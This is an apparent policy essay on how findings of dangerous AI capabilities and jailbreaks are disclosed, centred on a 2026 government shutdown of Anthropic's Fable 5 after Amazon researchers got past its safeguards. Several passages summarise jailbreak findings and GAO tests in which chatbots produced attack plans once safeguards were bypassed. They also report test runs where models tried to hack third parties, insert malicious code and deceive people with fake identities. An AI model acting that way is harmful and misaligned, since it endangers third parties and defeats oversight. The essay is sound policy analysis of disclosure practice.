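President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a defence-production law to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the US Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results. A developer would have had to report a dangerous test result even if no one had misused the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the detailed reporting rules, so the order left little evidence about whether such a duty works.

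A law could require developers to report to the government within days when their own tests put a model in their top danger category. The extra work would be small, because developers already have to make that judgement. There is a reasonable case for limiting mandatory reports to incidents. An incident is fairly easy to recognise, while almost every new model is better than the last at something alarming, and an office that receives hundreds of vague reports may miss the important one. But a high threshold for reporting capabilities can meet these concerns without removing the duty to report.

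### The voluntary tests and who should run them

The early-access scheme comes from a framework that Executive Order 14409 told agencies to design within 60 days. The White House finished it by the deadline, at the start of August 2026, and began discussing next steps, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports. The government has kept the details largely to itself, so the order is the best public guide to how the framework works:

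1. A developer with an unfinished model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using the classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. Confidentiality terms protect the developer's secrets.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model next and can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.
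4. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order rules out using this scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could therefore start testing on 1 September. This lead of as much as a month over defenders gives the government time to check a worrying result before more people hear of it, but a utility that isn't a trusted partner might learn nothing until the model's release. The order also covers only hacking, so it doesn't apply when a developer finds that its model can help make a biological weapon, even though defenders may need the time most in biology.

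People disagree about which agency should do the testing. In May, while the administration was still considering a review system, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposed that developers voluntarily share models with CAISI, in the Commerce Department. CISA would then fund precautions for governments and private organisations. The think tank thought existing law allowed this plan, but doubted that the president could make testing compulsory. The June order instead gave the central decision to the NSA. It doesn't name CAISI, and it gives Commerce only a consultative role, through NIST, CAISI's parent body.

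VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an encryption emergency. That may be true of encryption, but it seems too strong for ordinary testing, since CAISI already evaluates frontier models. The NSA's expertise in code-breaking also doesn't make it a good judge of virology. CAISI can speak more freely to companies and has no hacking mission, although it has its own interest in America's lead over foreign AI.

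A split like the one the foundation proposed seems better than the one in the order. CAISI would receive findings and run the first tests, CISA would warn the people at risk, and the NSA would advise when a case needs secret knowledge. The drawback is that a serious finding would pass through three agencies. CAISI should probably call in the NSA on the first day for findings about encryption, since the NSA is plainly the best judge of those.

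### What equities rules for AI would need

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process could not handle dangerous capabilities without changes, because it is designed for cases where the government knows about a flaw and the maker doesn't, whereas the developer usually learns of a dangerous capability first. A government vote to keep the capability secret would achieve little unless the developer also agreed to keep the model from other customers.

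The board would have to decide who may use the model, who should get a warning, and whether agencies may use the capability themselves in the meantime. Suppose CAISI finds that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into a common make of water-plant controller. The NSA might want to use the model against foreign plants with the same equipment. American towns would be worst off if the NSA did this while their own water companies knew nothing, as Windows users knew nothing about EternalBlue. The rules should therefore stop agencies from using a reported capability until the people at risk have had a warning and a set time to act.

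Intelligence officials would object that a warning to American water companies would soon reach foreign ones, making the capability less useful. They would be right, but the loss is smaller than it would be for a carefully hidden software flaw, because other developers are likely to build models with the same ability before long, so the advantage would have been brief anyway.

The exemption for flaws that agencies receive under confidentiality agreements would also have to end. Under Executive Order 14409, developers are expected to hand over their models subject to confidentiality and non-disclosure terms, so if the exemption carried over, agencies could withhold nearly every finding from the early-access scheme. The agreements should protect the developer's trade secrets but leave officials free to tell the board and the people at risk what the model can do.

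The equities board's yearly review is too slow for a capability that may be in a free model within months, so the board should repeat the review whenever a comparable model comes out. The developer should also have a right to reply in writing before the board decides. Software makers have no such right because telling them would reveal the flaw, but an AI developer already knows about the capability and can often show that older models have it too.

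None of this would be easy to enforce against an agency that wanted to cheat. An independent reviewer with access to the files, such as the senior judge who oversees the British process, would catch more cheating than the current American arrangement does.

### Which government?

Suppose the researcher lives in Britain, the chatbot's developer is in California, and the water plant is in Kenya. American officials are best placed to put pressure on the developer and test its next model. British officials are the easiest for her to reach and can repeat her test through the UK AI Security Institute, but they can't give orders to a Californian company. The Kenyan government is responsible for the plant but is the least likely of the three to hear about the finding.

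The encryption case shows that even a close ally can depend on another government for information. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA. Countries without access to those channels may have had to rely on the public notice of 2 December, which gave no guidance on which encryption to replace first.

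An American agency may also not want to warn some countries, because it may be spying on them. So a researcher who tells the American government can't assume that everyone at risk will be warned. Other governments have their own restrictions, such as China's limits on sharing unpublished software flaws abroad.

It makes sense to send each government the parts of the report it can act on. The researcher could send the full evidence to the developer and to a testing body in her own country, which can check it and contact its American counterpart. Kenya's national computer emergency team needs a warning that names the type of equipment and suggests precautions, but it doesn't need the prompts. Europe's new system for reporting exploited software flaws works partly like this, sending one filing to every EU country where the product is sold. No worldwide equivalent exists for AI findings, so for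 now she would have to find the Kenyan team's address herself or persuade the British body to pass the warning on.

Telling more than one government also gives the public a second opinion. After the encryption discovery, the NSA called for immediate acceleration, while the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse stressed that the dates were not optional. Because the NCSC has access to classified information, its decision not to move the deadline could help people judge how worried to be.

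## What does the Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026 show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had heard that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their release. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July. The order was probably an overreaction, given what officials could know at the time. But the case isn't a clean test of telling a government first, because Amazon had reportedly told Anthropic before it told the government, and most of the harm had other causes.

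### Three days in June

Like their successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public and Mythos only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for letting vetted organisations use its best hacking models for defence.

The US government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, US officials, Britain's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had also approved the release.

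*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* give the most detail on what happened next. Both news reports rely heavily on unnamed sources.

| Eastern time | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Documented by Anthropic |
| By Thursday 11 June | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak, and Amazon tells Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan, who give no exact time |
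| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions it to White House officials on a call about something else, then speaks to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable | An unnamed official; Anthropic's side describes no such warning |
| 1 p.m. | A caller from the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
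| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives | Documented by Anthropic; Bloomberg later published the letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Reported by Axios |

Fable had been public only since Tuesday, so Anthropic can't have had the finding for more than about two days before Jassy talked to officials. A delay that short would barely count as an embargo in software security.

It isn't clear how the government found out. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy brought the subject up almost by chance and stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Nolan (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning. Amazon won't discuss its conversations with governments. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls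 at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says Anthropic never refused a fix and received no details in the first call. An official told Fox that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. Anthropic's side says there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

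These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic argued on Friday that the jailbreak was minor and didn't justify withdrawing anything. Someone who had just demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes could easily have heard that as a refusal to fix the problem.

### What Amazon had found

Before the shutdown, Anthropic privately sent Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she describes a modest result. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for security help but did closely related repair work, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.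 Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than the paper justified.

Officials described something much worse. One told Axios that a company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos itself (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Fox, citing administration officials, reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Neither claim fits Moussouris's description or Anthropic's later comparison, in which weaker models did the same work.

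Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer and ran the comparison itself, so neither her review nor the comparison is fully independent. Her account still corrects Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which called the flaws the company had seen "previously known". A model can't have learned about freshly planted flaws from old security advisories, so finding them is better evidence of skill, even if other models have the same skill.

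A group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that their open letter had over 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June. It later had more than 100. The group argued that other models, including a Chinese one anyone could download, had the same ability. Stamos thought Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw, had alarmed officials. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

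The signatories know a lot about defending networks, and their warning about harm to defenders should be taken seriously. But they were in a poor position to judge the paper, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Many of them also use such models in their jobs or work for companies that sell security products.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique almost every time, so her first prediction seems to have been wrong, but it also interrupts more harmless coding, which seems to support her second. The public probably gained little from the filter, because when it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws.

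### The government's reasons for alarm

National security officials were worried about Mythos before Amazon tested anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that Anthropic wanted to add to Project Glasswing. Officials then learned of about 50 more. Reece (2026) quotes the Post on his blog as reporting that Anthropic took days to identify the new recipients, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company officials suspected of having ties to China.

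Anthropic's side says it quickly cut the company off when asked. The company named in other reports denies any link to China. Still, officials had just discovered that they didn't know who was using Mythos, which gave them a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurances about Fable.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He couldn't establish which group it was or how officials knew. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the group was the South Korean company, described differently, in which case Anthropic had already dealt with the problem. Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

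On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner said the general who heads the NSA had told him that, in an authorised test, Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* takes this from The Economist, so the account is third-hand. If it is even roughly true, a report that the public could get the same abilities through Fable would have sounded like an emergency.

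Anthropic had encouraged this view of its models. It had described the Mythos class as too dangerous for general release, and on 10 June Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Two days later he told officials by phone that a jailbreak didn't matter much. He may well have been right about this jailbreak, but they understandably found the change of tone hard to accept. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix or pause access.

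How far a technique can be extended is the hardest thing to judge in a few hours. A tester who gets one forbidden answer may have reached the technique's limit or may be close to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, but officials had no quick way to confirm that Amazon's technique wouldn't lead to one.

### Was it an overreaction?

The fair comparison is with what officials had by Friday evening. A large company with good engineers had given them a report, several other companies had called them, and they had been worried about Mythos for months. Anthropic had also argued to them that other models on sale to the public could do the same things.

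The government could have tested that argument the same day. GPT-5.5 and several Claude models were available to any customer, and CAISI belongs to the same department that sent the letter. When members of Congress asked whether the export-control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred them to CAISI. In S&P Global's account, he didn't describe any test of Amazon's technique. Nobody has said publicly that CAISI compared the models before 5:21 p.m., and if it didn't, the government skipped the easiest check it had.

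A few days' pause for Fable while CAISI did this work would have been defensible, but the order went well beyond that. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. Worries about who was on the Glasswing list might justify controls on Mythos, but then Amazon's finding would not be the reason for them.

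The order also distinguished users by nationality, which has little to do with jailbreaks. If Anthropic had been able to verify this, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but not a hospital's security team in France.

The order mainly hurt cyber defenders. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it cut off those in allied countries. The NSA, which was using Mythos, was also affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

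So the response looks out of proportion to the finding. Secret evidence of foreign misuse could change this judgement. But the government has had months to describe such evidence in general terms, and the public record contains only one anonymous suspicion.

Anthropic might have prevented the worst of the shutdown by voluntarily pausing Fable on Friday afternoon. The pause would have cost it a weekend of sales and might have saved it nearly three weeks of them. Anthropic had a reasonable objection, that a rule requiring withdrawal for any narrow jailbreak would stop almost every release in the industry, but it could have said so publicly while pausing. Like the officials, Anthropic had little time, and it couldn't have known how broad the order would be.

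### How much did the disclosure order matter?

If Amazon had told only Anthropic and agreed to wait 30 days, the June shutdown would probably not have happened. There might have been no new filter either, since Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a borderline case that its safeguards blocked mainly out of caution. The lack of a filter would have mattered little if other models really could do the same work.

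If Amazon had sent its paper to Anthropic and CAISI on the same day, with results from two older models attached, the government would have heard at least as early as it did. The first official to read the paper would also have been someone who could run the tests, rather than a Treasury secretary preoccupied with attacks on banks. That seems to matter more than whether the developer hears a day before the government.

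The order of disclosure matters even less given the NSA's earlier campaign. If the agency already wanted controls on Mythos, some other incident might have led to them.

**Anthropic and officials had no agreed measure of severity.** Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, while officials called it a threat to national security. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted afterwards would probably have rated the finding at its lowest level, because weaker models could produce the same results. That might not have helped much on 12 June, because officials distrusted the company and would have distrusted a rating it worked out itself. They needed a rating from someone else within hours, and no institution was set up to provide one.

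**Commerce used the wrong legal tool.** The June executive order on frontier models was voluntary and gave nobody the power to recall a model. Commerce therefore used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. American rules also count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. As a result, a concern about a chatbot's safeguards led to a restriction based on nationality, and then to a shutdown for Americans as well.

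Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Fable's users receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that a rival could train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

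Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision, and said that this kind of letter doesn't require such a review. If even one agency with technical staff had reviewed the decision, someone might have asked why Mythos was included. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* calls the affair a contested safety intervention made with the wrong instrument, which seems about right. Under a law that allowed a short, reviewable suspension of one product, officials could have paused Fable alone. Anthropic says it would support a power to block unsafe releases if the process were transparent and based on technical facts.

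The administration and Anthropic were already in court. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. Sacks, who had earlier accused the company of stirring up fear to win favourable regulation, denied that this quarrel was connected to the Fable order, and no document shows that it was. The quarrel probably made officials slower to believe Anthropic and quicker to see defiance, but the dispute over Mythos recipients probably did too, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

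Amazon's motives are also hard to tell. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells access to its models, so the shutdown hurt Amazon too. But it also develops competing models. Jassy told Bessent that all the leading models worried him, which would have been an odd way to damage one rival. Amazon's interests still make it an awkward source for such a warning. Much of the reporting on Anthropic's earlier troubles with the NSA comes from The Washington Post, which is owned by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

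A tester with no such ties would have faced fewer questions about motive, but would also have had no chance to mention the finding on a call with the White House. Officials acted on this report so fast partly because of who made it, and their speed left no one time to check whether the finding was serious.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, though a person close to the company told Reuters that the two sides were meeting almost every day. Officials had given different conditions for ending the controls. One said the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own systems, which might take weeks, while Sacks said Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak.

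On 26 June Commerce let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the phrase "significant progress" from the letter but doesn't explain what had changed. Four days later, after the new filter had been trained, the department lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate in its order.

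The episode changed how other companies behaved. After talks with officials, OpenAI at first limited three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, and said it didn't want such reviews to become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. The disclosures about encryption later that year show that developers didn't stop reporting altogether, but not how many smaller findings they kept to themselves.

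### What Anthropic promised

In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

Anthropic's own post is more specific. The company promises that when it identifies "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", it will investigate them quickly, grade them and "notify appropriate government counterparts". It will also give the government the resulting safeguards to test independently, and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them. For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, designated agencies will get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work alongside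 the testers.

The new promise fills a gap in Anthropic's earlier policy, which didn't require a notice when someone got around a model's safeguards. It still has no deadline and doesn't name an office. Anthropic also decides what counts as significant before it notifies anyone. It considered Amazon's finding minor, so under this wording it could have kept the report to itself, and officials would again have heard about it first from Amazon.

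A better rule would require Anthropic to send CAISI a short notice within a day of receiving any credible outside report about a frontier model's hacking safeguards, even one it considers trivial. The notice would include Anthropic's provisional grade for the report and the results from weaker models. CAISI would receive many notices that needed no action. But if another company's chief executive then called the Treasury, someone in the government could say that they had already seen the report and whether they agreed with the grade.

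## When should the public be told, and how much?

The public should usually learn that a serious danger exists, and roughly how serious it is, once the developer has had a short time to respond. Very few people need to know how to reproduce it. Officials followed no common rule for disclosure in 2026. The US government reportedly told its main AI testing centre to stop publishing, while Britain's institute kept reporting results. Investigators working for the US Congress published the outcome of covert tests on four popular chatbots, but removed the details.

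### What people can do with the information

Suppose the researcher with the water-plant plan wants to publish a post. She could reveal only that the danger exists, also say how severe it is, or add the prompts and the plan. How much she should include depends on what she hopes readers will do.

If a tester finds that a model can help someone attack a plant's control systems, a public post won't help households much, because they can do little to protect themselves. The tester can warn the plant's operators privately. Public warnings work better when ordinary people have to act. A family that hears about scams using cloned voices can agree to hang up and call back, without knowing how criminals make the recordings.

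If a tester wants to push a slow developer to act, readers need to know the developer's name, the date of her report and roughly how severe the problem is. Google's Project Zero already publishes little more than a product's name and two dates when it first reports a software flaw.

Other researchers can't check a tester's claim by repeating her test if they know only that it succeeded, but they don't all need her method. A second team could receive the method in confidence and publish whether they got the same result. Everyone else could judge the test from the number of attempts, the success rate, the models she compared and how she graded the answers. She can also post a cryptographic fingerprint of her full report, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but lets her prove later what she had written and when.

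Voters and legislators need to know what models can do in general, how often safeguards fail and whether companies repair them. They learn more from regularly published results than from one frightening example. They also need to know who decides to keep a finding secret and by what rules. Officials can publish that without revealing anything dangerous.

### What publication gives away

Attackers gain most from learning the method for eliciting a dangerous capability, and a little from knowing that one exists. When researchers published software flaws in full, attacks began sooner, but that evidence doesn't cover notices that leave out the details. A developer that hosts its model can watch for a rush of attempts and close the accounts involved. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, so even a vague notice about such a model carries more risk.

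Rival developers learn from announcements too. According to Tech Policy Press, a speaker at a House subcommittee hearing described a model too dangerous for public release. The speaker said roughly 50 large companies had received it so that they could find and fix flaws. A developer can hardly brief 50 companies without its rivals hearing about it and learning that such a model is possible. That knowledge probably speeds rivals up only slightly when the dangerous capability comes from general progress in programming, but it could help them more when the result is surprising, such as a new way to attack encryption.

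Publication can also cause alarm, but secrecy doesn't reliably prevent it. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* relies on one unnamed official, who described a test on highly secure computers. People who hear only the headline can't tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether anyone else could find them. Information about severity helps, but people may not trust it if they can't tell what it refers to, as happened with the encryption warning of December 2026.

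### From silence to regular reports

Charnock and colleagues compare several levels of publicity for outside assessments, from saying nothing to publishing regular, detailed reports. They have in mind evaluators who work inside a company and examine how it monitors and restrains its own AI agents. Outsiders can't easily exploit weaknesses in an internal system, so publishing details about it is safer than publishing details about a public chatbot.

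Developers are probably most willing to give access to evaluators who will publish nothing, but then developers face no public pressure to fix what the evaluators find. Publishing only the purpose and dates of an assessment at least shows that it took place, but it can mislead readers into assuming that the evaluators found nothing wrong.

A summary gives the main findings, the evaluators' access and the limits of their work. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers and evaluators may disagree about what to include, and that evaluators may be pressured to leave out a near miss because it hurt nobody. A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence and the open questions, so readers can tell firm conclusions from tentative ones. It also takes longer to clear for release and may expose more weaknesses.

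Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would keep editorial control. The developer could point out errors but remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and readers would learn whether the removals affect the conclusions. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out, with regular updates. Outsiders could then see whether a finding led to a fix, which they seldom can today.

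How much the public is told depends largely on what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The commercial category is worryingly broad, since almost any serious finding could cost a company sales.

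Practice so far is mixed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR nonpublic information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without needing their approval. The published version still lacks some supporting context, and METR didn't mark each omission.

The agreement could keep the purpose and dates of the assessment public even if a developer uses an exit clause to block the findings. A missing report would then look suspicious if the company's other assessments had all produced one. That might discourage developers from using the clause, but readers would still not know what the evaluators had found.

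For findings about dangerous capabilities, the following levels seem reasonable:

| Finding | What to publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of a hosted model | A summary without the method | After the fix, or after a few weeks if there is none |
| A capability that defenders must prepare for | A summary that names the kind of target | After a private warning has given defenders time to act |
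| Help with biological weapons | A short statement of the severity, without the tasks that succeeded | After the fix |
| A failure of a developer's internal controls | A detailed report | After the repair |
| An answer no better than a published manual | A detailed report, minus any technique that might unlock something worse | At once |
| Progress across many models | Regular reports with comparable scores | On a fixed schedule |

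Biological capabilities are the hardest case, because a short public statement gives other scientists almost nothing to check. The best substitute for outside scrutiny is to have a vetted second team check the findings, although the public then has to trust two groups of testers instead of seeing the evidence.

### What official testers published

In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, expanded its voluntary programme to cover unreleased models from Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, as Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters. Five weeks later, a newspaper reported, citing several unnamed people, that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

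National security gives the government some reason for caution. A public ranking of models by hacking ability could help a foreign spy agency decide which one to steal. But attackers can't learn how to carry out an attack from a score, and they can test models already on sale for themselves.

Withholding test results also has a drawback, which became clear within days. When the government moved against Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, official scores for older models would have helped outsiders judge whether the disputed jailbreak added anything new. Without those scores, outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic's own comparison. Even CAISI's good opinion of Fable's safeguards reached the public through Anthropic.

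The government has also kept its framework for testing unreleased models mostly secret. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government promptly released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages revealed little except that two senior White House technology officials took part in the discussions.

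Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. In September, she expected to agree soon on a timetable for further records. The precedent is moderately encouraging, since EFF received a largely readable copy of the government's policy on software flaws, though only after about 20 months.

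Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train its model to look harmless on them, and attackers could use them as a guide. Neither concern applies to the deadlines, the offices that decide, the general standard for holding a model back or a company's right to object. If officials can keep a product off the market, they should make all of these public.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AISI in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. In one, a model tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. In others, models created fake online identities to deceive people. Readers can learn from this description what kind of thing went wrong and how often, but not how to repeat it.

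The results also reflect on the institute, whose researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. A source told Axios that the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and OpenAI said the test conditions did not represent ordinary use. Readers need this context to decide how worried to be.

Publishing some results doesn't seem to have stopped developers from working with the institute. In 2025 OpenAI gave it test models without guardrails and unreleased versions of its safeguards, according to CyberScoop, and the institute was still testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The institute has published how many hours its testers needed to jailbreak various models, which lets outsiders follow the trend without learning the techniques. Outsiders don't know what it withholds, though, and a developer might become less helpful after a result that hurt its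 sales.

### The attack plans that congressional investigators obtained

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and is not part of the administration, didn't follow the administration's reported policy of silence. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (U.S. Government Accountability Office, 2026) reports that all four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours each, two for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

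The four companies learned of the tests before the public did. GAO interviewed officials from each company and printed their comments in its report, so they must have known by 16 October, when GAO sent the report to Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the study. Outside experts had also seen parts of the plans so that they could judge for GAO whether the attacks would work. One was a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The public got the report on 18 November, 33 days after the senator and about seven months after the tests.

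ABC News also reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies "upon request". If so, a company that didn't ask may have received less than it needed to repair its safeguards. All four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, but that doesn't show that any of them fixed the weaknesses GAO had used. GAO should have sent each company the full record of that company's test without waiting to be asked, and well before the report was ready.

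In the public version, GAO labelled the chatbots A to D and didn't disclose which one had produced which plan. It also removed specific results and model information to prevent misuse, redacted its re-creation of one attack timeline, and altered a simulated image of a drone attack. Readers learn the type of target and that the plan named a place, but not which place.

Hiding the chatbots' names was reasonable because GAO ran the experiment only once on each, using one of the two scenarios. A table with names would have looked like a safety ranking, which such a small test can't support. All four failed, so customers had no safe choice to switch to. But anonymity also meant that no company had to answer for its own result.

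The published details are less useful to people who might need to protect themselves. An electricity company can learn that two chatbots selected substations in major cities, but it would need a private warning to know whether its own were among them.

GAO was fairly careful about severity. On its web page for the report, it notes that the information wasn't new and that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. It also warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. With one run each, nobody can calculate how often an attacker would succeed. A headline about chatbots planning terrorist attacks leaves all this out, so some alarm was probably unavoidable.

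The clearest benefit was political. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks. Legislators can question the companies without knowing the prompts the testers used. But few testers can count on this effect, because few have a future committee chair ready to act on their results.

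### If the developer and the government both want silence

A developer may want to keep a danger secret because it fears lawsuits, and a government may want the same because it hopes to use the capability itself or has already approved the model. If the water-plant researcher reports to them first, the developer has time to send a lawyer's letter and officials have time to ask her to wait, citing national security. If she publishes first, nobody can suppress the finding. Water companies, legislators and rival developers also learn of it at the same time, so no one gains an advantage by hearing early.

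This extends the old argument for full disclosure in software by treating the government as another party that may keep a report to itself. Past cases give it some support, including the NSA's long use of EternalBlue and Hewlett-Packard's legal threats against researchers. In 2026 the government, which reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing, also reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on encryption.

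The argument is convincing about motives but much less convincing about who should hear first. A tester who has signed no confidentiality agreement can tell the developer and a government that she will publish a summary in three weeks. If they do nothing, she has lost only those three weeks. She can guard against threats by leaving a copy with a lawyer or a trusted tester in another country. She most needs the freedom to publish later, and she can keep it while giving the developer a chance to fix the model.

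Publicity also achieves less than its advocates assume, since Casper and his colleagues found little evidence that policymakers act on published findings. More attackers than officials may notice a post by an unknown researcher.

Two parties who both want silence may have a good reason for it. If a model helps people make a dangerous virus and no defence is available yet, a public warning might mostly help those looking for such a model. The researcher can't always tell a good reason from an excuse, but she can ask why they want silence, who is working on a defence and when the silence will end. If they refuse to answer even in general terms, she has more reason to distrust them.

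Silence among those who know about a dangerous capability may not last. In the encryption case, a public warning eventually came, though a lone tester has less influence than the companies had in that case.

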